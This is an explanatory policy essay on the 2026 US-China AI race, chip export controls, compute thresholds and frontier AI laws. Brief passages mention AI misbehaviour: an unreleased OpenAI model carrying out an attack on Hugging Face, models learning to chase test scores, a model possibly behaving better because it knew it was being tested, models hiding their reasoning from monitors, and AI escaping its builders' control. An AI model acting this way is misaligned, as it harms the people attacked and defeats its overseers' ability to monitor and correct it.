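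An American delay would probably also slow Chinese companies somewhat, because developers that are behind save time by copying the leaders' published methods and by training their own models on the answers of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. If the leaders release less, the followers have less to copy. This would reduce China's gain from the delay but not remove it, because Chinese companies also do original research.

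### How large is the lead, and can export controls protect it?

The 93-day gap probably understates the American lead because it leaves out unreleased models. Nobody outside the companies can measure the true lead, but Barry estimates that the gap in hacking skills is six to seven months.

China's main handicap is a shortage of computing power. In December 2025 Trump decided to license sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but no longer top-of-the-line AI chip, to Chinese buyers. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". An essay from the think tank Brookings defended looser controls, arguing that strict ones might not work and would cut American suppliers off from the world's largest chip market. The essay also relied on evidence that AI progress had plateaued, but progress in 2026 has refuted that part of the argument.

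In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were building up their own chip industry, which Bessent thought was "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Bessent was defending his own government's policy, but the few orders are a difficulty for both supporters and opponents of selling chips to China. They suggest that sales will not keep China dependent on American suppliers, and that withholding chips encourages China to make its own.

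Some advanced chips also reach China despite export controls. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range shows how little officials know about where the chips go. A Chinese company can also rent time on American chips in another country's data centre, which requires no smuggling.

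The US Commerce Department announced a rule against such rentals on November 15, 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and it took effect four days later. According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a foreign data centre now needs a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on. Qualifying American-owned customers in those five countries are exempt.

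If these controls work, they weaken the argument that China will win, because a country with a longer lead can use some of it to work on safety. Amodei reasons in roughly this way. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei used his September essay to ask the industry to slow down and Washington to act against chip smuggling and remote access. But a longer lead improves safety only if the leading country uses it to slow down, and the controls also make it easier for Beijing to see any talk of slowing down as a way of keeping China behind.

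### Would losing the lead be worse than an accident?

Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". An authoritarian government with much better AI than everyone else could use it to watch its own citizens more closely, break into other countries' computers and threaten their armies. Someone who shares this fear can accept a considerable risk of accidents to prevent a Chinese lead.

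The harm from losing a lead depends on how much a few months matter. In most technologies, a country that is three months behind loses some sales, but three months could be decisive if recursive self-improvement put the first country permanently ahead. In that case, people would also have the least time to notice and correct mistakes. The more a small lead matters, the more dangerous it is to hurry, and critics of the race have built a larger argument on this connection.

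### Does a race to superintelligence defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the same assumptions that make a race look attractive are reasons not to race. They assume that superintelligence would give the country that built it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. From these assumptions they derive three dangers.

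- **War.** A government that expects a rival to gain permanent dominance has a strong reason to attack before the rival finishes.
- **Loss of control.** A system powerful enough to defeat another great power may also be powerful enough to defeat the people who built it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to control it.
- **Concentrated power.** Even if the builders keep control, the few people who command the system could override the courts, the legislature and the voters of their own country. A democracy that raced to protect its freedom could lose it by winning.

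On this view, neither government wants to race if it is confident the other will hold back. That makes their rivalry an assurance game, and giving each side a way to check on the other could be enough to stop the race.

The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is persuasive if superintelligence would be decisive. It is weaker if AI gives a country a large advantage that falls well short of dominance, such as better weapons and faster economic growth. A rival would be unlikely to start a war over that, the builders would be less likely to lose control, and each government would still want to be ahead. Governments don't know in advance which kind of AI they will get, and the same data centres and research lead towards both. A leader could accept the paper's whole argument and still approve the next step, because no single step looks like a bid for superintelligence.

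Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on governments seeing the danger. If one government expects to stay in control of its AI, even a cautious rival may race.

### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think fear of attack could restrain rival governments. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs, use malicious software to attack the power supply of its data centres and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If each government knows the other would do this, neither has much reason to make a bid for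 dominance, because it would be likely to fail.

They see this as both a description of the current situation and a proposal. To make it more stable, they recommend that governments make clear in advance what they would attack and how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and let others see enough of their work to avoid a mistaken attack. They also want to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and to build up each country's own supply of chips. This gives governments a reason largely unrelated to domestic safety to monitor training, because a country that can show what its developers are doing is less likely to provoke an attack.

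The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways. A better training method may be harder to detect than a missile launch, because it may exist only in a few researchers' files. It is also unclear what would count as a bid for dominance. For example, Claude took over a growing share of Anthropic's research during 2026, and it is hard to say when a rival should have felt threatened.

Sabotage might not achieve much, either. A company that loses a training run can start again from a saved copy, and one that loses a data centre may have others. A government that wants more than a few weeks' delay has to keep attacking, and an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. A government that fears sabotage also has strong reason to hide its data centres or defend them well, which would weaken deterrence further. Hendrycks and colleagues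 can answer that the temptation to sabotage exists whether or not anyone writes a doctrine about it. That temptation is a good reason for governments to talk about what would provoke them, but it doesn't show that threats will slow a race.

### Where Washington stands

Trump's first response to the September calls was hostile. He called the warnings exaggerated, blamed "negative forces" (NPR, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*) and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). European governments also ruled out a halt (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). In Congress, the parties were divided and had done little (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

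Trump has since become more willing to discuss the dangers with China, but not to slow American companies down. After a summit in Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In his November 19 speech in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "globalist regulation" but also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. The next day he said that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs reports. Bessent said they had also agreed that people must be involved in any major military decision.

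The agreement on military decisions covers how armies use AI and does not limit what developers may train. Nobody has published details of the guardrails, and Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, found that the trip produced little beyond a joint statement. Washington's only binding measure on AI in the week of the summit was the rule that cut off China's remote access to chips. Bessent said after the meeting that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

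Two events could change the American position. The Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Where Beijing stands

Chinese officials rejected an American plan to slow down, though they worry about some of the same dangers. On September 14, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Castillo and Chan report that the state-run *Global Times* also dismissed the essay, but that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for the country to move faster on a system for managing AI security risks.

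Scott Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the refusal probably reflects the state of relations between the two countries more than a settled view. In Leicht and Singer's (2026) *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, he thinks China's position may change as its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

Beijing's language became more serious that autumn. On November 3 the economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. Such standards could cover training, which China's existing rules hardly touch, but the agency has not yet published text showing whether they will.

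On November 16, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not call for AI to slow down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

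Three days later Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The foreign ministry's account describes no mechanism for doing so (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). China has also been building its own international AI governance body and backing open-weight models (Euronews, 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*). Releasing open weights is hard to reconcile with a slowdown, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

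## Why regulate training as well as release and use, and which training runs?

A government that can't yet reach an agreement with its rivals can still regulate developers on its own territory. Most laws on dangerous products apply when a company sells the product or somebody uses it. Rules on training apply earlier, when officials know less about the danger and may hold up research that would have harmed nobody. Supporters therefore have to show that rules on release and use would miss something important. They also need a way to identify the few training runs that warrant regulation.

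### The case for acting before release

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made the first full case for regulating development, citing three problems. Developers can't reliably predict which dangerous abilities a model will acquire, and testing may not reveal them all. Once a model is in wide use, people keep finding ways around its safeguards. Abilities also spread quickly from one developer to others. In February 2023, for example, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within a week users had posted the weights on public websites.

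Supporters of rules on training have since relied on four main arguments, which are not equally strong.

**Harm can occur before release.** Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that companies use models internally before selling them and may never release some models. This was mostly a prediction until 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

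Outsiders can't use the most capable models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese-language report on Kaplan's December paper, gives scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability. The company's best internal model scored 186.3 in November, and its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. Epoch AI reports that the top score on the original index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the two scales are roughly comparable, the gap is about six months of progress at that average rate. A regulator who examines only released models would therefore be some months behind the most advanced ones.

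**Thieves can steal a model's weights before release.** A thief who copies them gets a working model, possibly without the safeguards that the developer meant to add. A security duty that begins at release comes too late to prevent this. People can easily accept this argument whatever they believe about AI escaping human control. Developers have their own reasons to guard their weights, but a theft could harm the public far more than it would harm the developer.

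Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. This is a good reason to inspect the model before publication, but it doesn't show that the government must act during training. A law could let companies train whatever they liked and require a test before they publish the weights.

**Large training runs are few, but hard to identify from outside.** Only a handful of companies can afford the largest runs, so inspecting them should be easier than policing millions of users. But the runs can be short. If a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a data centre with 100,000 such chips would finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 29 days and a 10²⁵ FLOP run in three. Someone watching from outside can see the building and estimate its electricity use, but can't tell whether the chips are training one large model, running thousands of experiments or serving customers.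 A regulator would need reports from the developers or from the companies that rent them chips.

Anderljung and colleagues suggest that governments could eventually require a licence to develop the riskiest models. To get one, a developer might have to protect its models' weights, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. They compare this to American rules that require experimental aircraft to have a special certificate before a test flight, and holders of dangerous germs and toxins to register and accept inspections. They thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023, and should be used only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder rules seemed inadequate.

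### Would rules on use be enough?

The same ability can be helpful or harmful depending on who uses it and why. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of phishing (tricking people by email into giving away passwords or money). A model asked to write a persuasive email usually can't tell whether the recipient is a customer or a victim. They conclude that the main defences belong downstream, in email filters and web browsers, for example. A regulator who follows this reasoning would set rules for hospitals, banks and other users rather than for the model's developer.

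Narayanan and Kapoor think of AI as a technology like electricity, which changes society over decades because organizations need time to learn how to use it. They expect people to stay in control of AI during that time. They also warn that restricting who may build powerful models would concentrate the technology in a few companies and leave society more fragile if one failed. They prefer policies that would help under many assumptions about the future, such as stronger defences, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

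Rules on use work well when the user is a hospital, which a regulator can identify and fine. They do little to stop a criminal group that wants to make a pathogen, and they don't cover agents that misbehave during a developer's own tests, before any customer uses them. Slow adoption also offers less protection inside AI companies, which face few of the obstacles that delay hospitals. At Anthropic, for example, Claude came to lead about a quarter of research and development within six months.

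Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor want is nevertheless compatible with mild rules on training. Incident reports, for example, are just as useful when the model is unreleased. The disagreement is mainly about licences and limits, which make sense only if AI could cause a disaster too large or too fast to repair afterwards. People who expect society to have years to notice and adapt have little reason to accept such restrictions.

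Others would rely on liability, which does not require the government to list dangerous models. Liability is weakest against the largest disasters, which would cost more than any company could pay. Anderljung and colleagues would regulate development only where the possible harm is too serious for remedies after the event to be enough, which leaves ordinary accidents to the courts.

A government could strengthen liability by requiring developers to buy insurance. Insurers would then have their own reasons to inspect a developer's precautions before anything went wrong. The government would still face the same problem of deciding which developers the rule should cover.

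### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Rules often cost a small company almost as much as a large one. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on it, while one with $20 million spends 25%. A start-up may also run out of money while it waits for a licence. Established companies may therefore welcome a licensing system that keeps competitors out.

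AI companies may also influence the officials who regulate them. Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise. AI regulation is especially vulnerable because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. *Frontier AI Regulation* itself illustrates the difficulty, since seven of its 24 authors were affiliated with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

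Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that licensing could centralize power in the licensed companies. They suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply, independent experts, rotation of staff within the agency and a waiting period before officials may work for companies they regulated. These precautions are sensible, but an agency that pays much less than the developers would still struggle to hire and keep people who can challenge them.

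David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, made a version of this objection in October 2026, when Anthropic was circulating a draft safety bill in Congress. The bill treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. Sacks wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he added that better-funded companies could absorb the costs more easily, and that training leading models took about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

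A rough calculation supports part of his case. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $1.80 an hour to rent, a 10²⁵ FLOP run costs about $12.5 million and a 10²⁶ FLOP run about $125 million. These figures exclude staff and experiments, but many start-ups can raise $12.5 million. A 10²⁵ FLOP threshold on its own could therefore cover companies far from the frontier.

Legislators can deal with this by exempting small companies from the expensive duties. California already reserves its stricter duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up can probably afford to notify an agency and write a safety document, so the objection is much weaker against existing laws than against a licence that officials could delay or refuse.

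Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers. The company believes it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, so more of its models fall between the two thresholds, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This makes the proposal look less self-serving, but it doesn't address Sacks's point that a rich company can bear the same costs more easily.

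Keeping out competitors has mixed effects on safety. In the race model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms put less of their resources into speed when there are fewer of them. But a licensing system that produced this benefit would also make the public more dependent on the few companies left.

### How a compute threshold works

Under any of these systems, the law has to say which models it covers. A developer needs to know before training begins whether its model is covered, so the law can't rely only on what the finished model can do. Anderljung and colleagues proposed training compute as one possible test and gave 10²⁶ FLOP as an example. President Biden used the same number in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025.

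The rule of thumb for pretraining compute can be written as a formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

For each token, the model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights then takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to about six operations per weight.

For a model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is between the European threshold of 10²⁵ and the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. With the same amount of text, a developer would need about 1.1 trillion weights to reach 10²⁶.

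An inspector can check the estimate against the hardware. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16,000 chips would take about 65 days to do 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A company that rents out the chips can make this calculation without seeing the model or its training data.

Many modern models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and only those weights count in the formula. A model with a trillion weights that uses 50 billion for each token needs 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is below both thresholds. Reinforcement learning needs a separate calculation, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. California's law counts this compute too. It is less clear how to count the compute a developer spends on a large model when it uses that model's answers to train a small one.

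### A first filter

Heim (2024) argues in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that crossing a compute threshold should trigger further scrutiny but shouldn't by itself decide how the government treats a model. Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it without learning trade secrets. More capable models usually take more compute to train, so a developer that cuts compute to avoid the law will probably also get a weaker model. And because large runs are expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

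Heim and Leonie Koessler developed this case in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They recommend using compute as an initial filter, then looking more closely at the models it selects. Hospitals screen patients similarly, giving many people a cheap test and a few an expensive one.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, though being listed as an author didn't imply agreement with every claim. A year later, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly to support such thresholds. Newer small models often beat older large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, from 2023. By the formula above, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to pretrain and Falcon almost 4 × 10²⁴, more than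 five times as much.

Hooker also points out that developers can improve a model in ways that training compute hardly reflects, such as choosing better data, connecting the model to tools or letting it reason for longer before it answers. If governments do use compute, Hooker recommends adjusting the threshold as the field advances, for example by covering a fixed percentage of the largest models, and combining it with other measures of risk.

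Her comparison shows that compute is a poor way to rank models from different years. This is a smaller problem for Heim's proposal, because a regulator could still use compute to identify which of this year's models are most likely to be dangerous. False alarms do little harm if they lead only to a little paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because nobody then examines it. The proposal therefore depends on how soon a developer can build a dangerous model below the threshold.

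### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP now would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives a much lower figure. Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public body of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains amount to a 44-fold improvement in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

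| | Compute needed if efficiency grows sixfold a year | Compute needed if it grows 1.9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.3 × 10²⁵ |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| In three years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

The compute needed to train a model with this ability falls below the European threshold after about 15 months in the first case and more than three and a half years in the second.

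The size of the training runs may explain much of the difference. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes many new methods that help little in small runs and a great deal in large ones. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million times less than 10²⁶. The sixfold figure is therefore probably the better guide for frontier developers, but no single rate applies to everyone. Patel and Han tested only public methods and data, so developers whom no law covered could still get the slower improvement.

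Heim notes that it isn't clear whether legislators should keep lowering the threshold. It depends on the danger. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon is no less dangerous when it becomes cheaper to train, so a threshold meant to catch such models has to fall. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the necessary run would cost about $600,000 in three years, by the same calculation that gave $125 million for 10²⁶ FLOP. So many organizations could then afford it that regulating training would hardly be practical. Governments would have to rely mainly on the downstream defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and the years before then would be useful mostly for building them.

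Other dangers come from abilities that nobody has seen before, or from AI that speeds up its own development. These are most likely to appear first in the leading models. A threshold meant for them should be based on the size of those models' training runs and would have to rise if the runs grew, so a single number can't cover both kinds of danger for long.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

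On December 4, Kaplan and McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases considerably less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. McCandlish clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), so Anthropic didn't reach the low figure by leaving out the later stages of training.

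Anthropic hasn't said which models it means. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that several of the company's smaller Opus models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the statement is consistent with its largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Mythos used about 10²⁷ FLOP. If these guesses are right, the laws in California and New York still apply to Anthropic because of its largest models, but the duties that apply to individual frontier models don't cover many of its other models.

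The laws may miss more models in future. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research. A law that relied on that threshold alone would not cover such a developer. The European threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models, but Anthropic hasn't said how many of its models also fall below it.

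Since June, Anthropic has recommended a compute threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, but acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other developers use. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, lowering the threshold to a tenth offsets only about 15 months of gains.

The disclosure also weakens Sacks's comparison. He took 10²⁷ FLOP as typical of leading models, but Anthropic advanced the frontier with less than a tenth of that, so a threshold of 10²⁵ is closer to the frontier than he supposed, at least for one of the leading companies. The disclosure is also a problem for proposed treaties that would limit compute, since a secret project might need fewer chips than the treaties' designers assumed.

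Compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, according to Kaplan, because developers use huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A company's total compute can therefore indicate what the company can do, even if the size of its largest training run doesn't.

### Measuring the model instead

A law could use several other measures to decide whom it covers.

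| Measure | When a regulator can know it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Each ability needs less compute every year |
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Misses what a model learns in reinforcement learning |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | During training, and more reliably near the end | Testers may fail to find an ability |
| Combined index of ability | After training | Measures general ability, which isn't the same as danger |
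| Company spending | Before training | Misses small, efficient developers |

Tests for dangerous abilities are the most direct way to measure the risks the law is meant to reduce. If a model can't help anyone make a weapon, its size hardly matters for that danger. But nobody can test a model before its training begins. A developer can test unfinished versions and predict a large model's abilities from smaller ones, as Anderljung and colleagues recommend, but these predictions are sometimes wrong. Tests are therefore better for deciding which safeguards a model needs than for deciding who must notify the government before training.

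Pretraining loss gives an earlier signal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses on November 22. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after they had improved at understanding and monitoring their models. According to 机器之心's summary of his reasons, loss captures general ability in one number, remains useful when ordinary tests have become too easy, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

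Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's losses and calling loss "an excellent research tool", but he thinks limits based on it have three drawbacks. The first is that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own models show how large that gain can be:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
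| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

The second drawback is that a developer can easily make its loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by changing how fast the model learns towards the end of pretraining or by training it partly on a different objective. Customers pay for ability, not low loss, so a company that wanted a lower score on an ability test would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result.

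Kaplan's third concern is that limits on pretraining would push companies to put smaller pretrained models through much more intense reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments for this, and a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to chase high scores instead of doing the task properly. In an automated check of four related Claude models, the misbehaviour score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, which suggests that a better pretrained model may be easier to align.

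This evidence is weak, as Kaplan acknowledges. The largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the test. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

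### A combined index of ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the first problem because it measures finished models. It uses the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which places models and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on the same scale. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The method looks for the values that best fit all known results, assuming that

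expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the questions right. If a is 0.1, a model 20 points above the difficulty should get 88%, one 40 points above 98%, and one 60 points above 99.8%. The last two scores are nearly the same, so the index needs harder benchmarks as models improve. The index can compare two models that never took the same test if results from other models connect the tests they did take.

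For regulators, an index has the advantage that it doesn't go out of date when training becomes more efficient. A model that scores 150 is about as capable whether its developer used 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Retesting can also account for improvements a developer makes after the original training run.

But an index of general ability doesn't measure danger. A model designed only for biology could be more dangerous than a general one with a higher score. The scale also depends on statistical assumptions, so a ten-point rise near the top may not represent the same improvement as one lower down. Claude's 179.4 is hard to compare with GPT-6.2 Astra's 176.4 because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. A legal threshold would need a common testing procedure and someone other than the developer to check the results.

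Loss and ability don't always move together, either. METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as before, but the index had not accelerated to match. Kaplan therefore proposes using several measures together. Loss would serve as an early warning, and the index would measure finished models. Tests would check whether a model could evade monitoring, and developers would track how much AI was speeding up AI development. This would be harder to game than a single number, but also harder to write into law, and someone would have to decide what to do when the measures conflicted.

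### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose an approach that would avoid much of this problem. The law would apply to companies with certain characteristics, such as very high spending on AI research and development, and would cover those companies' activities as a whole. Bank regulators similarly supervise the whole institution and not just each loan.

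Several facts favour this approach over thresholds for individual models. A developer can combine a modest pretraining run with heavy reinforcement learning, or use one model to train another. A developer's security, supervision of agents and treatment of staff who raise concerns also affect every model it builds. An inspector who looked only at the size of OpenAI's training runs would have learned nothing about the failures behind the Hugging Face attack. Four of the five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation in November fit this approach at least as well as rules for single models. One of the four is the use of embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting access to a company.

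Spending also changes more slowly than the compute needed for a given ability, and auditors already know how to check it. Spending is a better measure than revenue because a start-up may have billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell. A high threshold would address much of Sacks's objection, since a company that trained one model for $12.5 million would be far below it.

Companies could try to avoid the rule by splitting their work between subsidiaries or partners, so the law would have to count related companies together. It would also have to define AI research narrowly enough to leave out a retailer that spends heavily on AI to manage its warehouses. More fundamentally, the rule relies on dangerous abilities remaining expensive to develop. It would miss a small developer that made a major discovery, or a group that fine-tuned a powerful open-weight model for a few thousand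 dollars.

A law could reduce these gaps by imposing basic duties, such as security and notification, on any developer that spends heavily or carries out a large training run. Tests of the model could then determine which safeguards it needs. Using two criteria would make the law harder to evade, and basing the strictest duties on tests would mean that a company didn't bear their cost merely because it was large. Such a law would still do little about a cheap model built by people who ignored it.

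## What do governments require of frontier developers now?

No law in force in the European Union, the United States or China requires a developer to get permission before starting a training run. The European Union comes closest to regulating training, because a developer that plans to sell a large model there may have to report it before training ends. Three US states have passed laws that require companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. China mainly controls what public AI services may produce. The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises and improvised intervention, although by December 2026 Congress had several much stricter bills before it.

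### The European Union

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this category. A developer can argue that its model doesn't, and the European Commission can add models trained with less. The duties began in August 2025, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market when the duties began comply.

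A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will cross it, so the deadline can fall before training has finished. The developer must also test the model, including by having people attack it, reduce any serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Act covers risks that arise during development as well as those that follow a release.

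The EU AI Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main pretraining run, but the law would generally not cover even a very dangerous model if the company never offered it in the EU.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, test models at set points during training and give the Commission's AI Office a report before release. They must report a theft of weights within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

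The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The amendment also bans apps that make fake nude pictures of people, starting December 2, 2026. Neither change loosens the rules on frontier models.

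### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

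Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects its model weights and handles the risk of a model escaping control during internal use. These companies must send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find from internal use. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

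SB 53 applies to what a company does internally before it releases a model, but officials cannot use it to stop a training run or block a model. It also lets each company decide how strict its framework should be. This gives companies a reason to promise less, since they break the law only if they fail to keep their promises.

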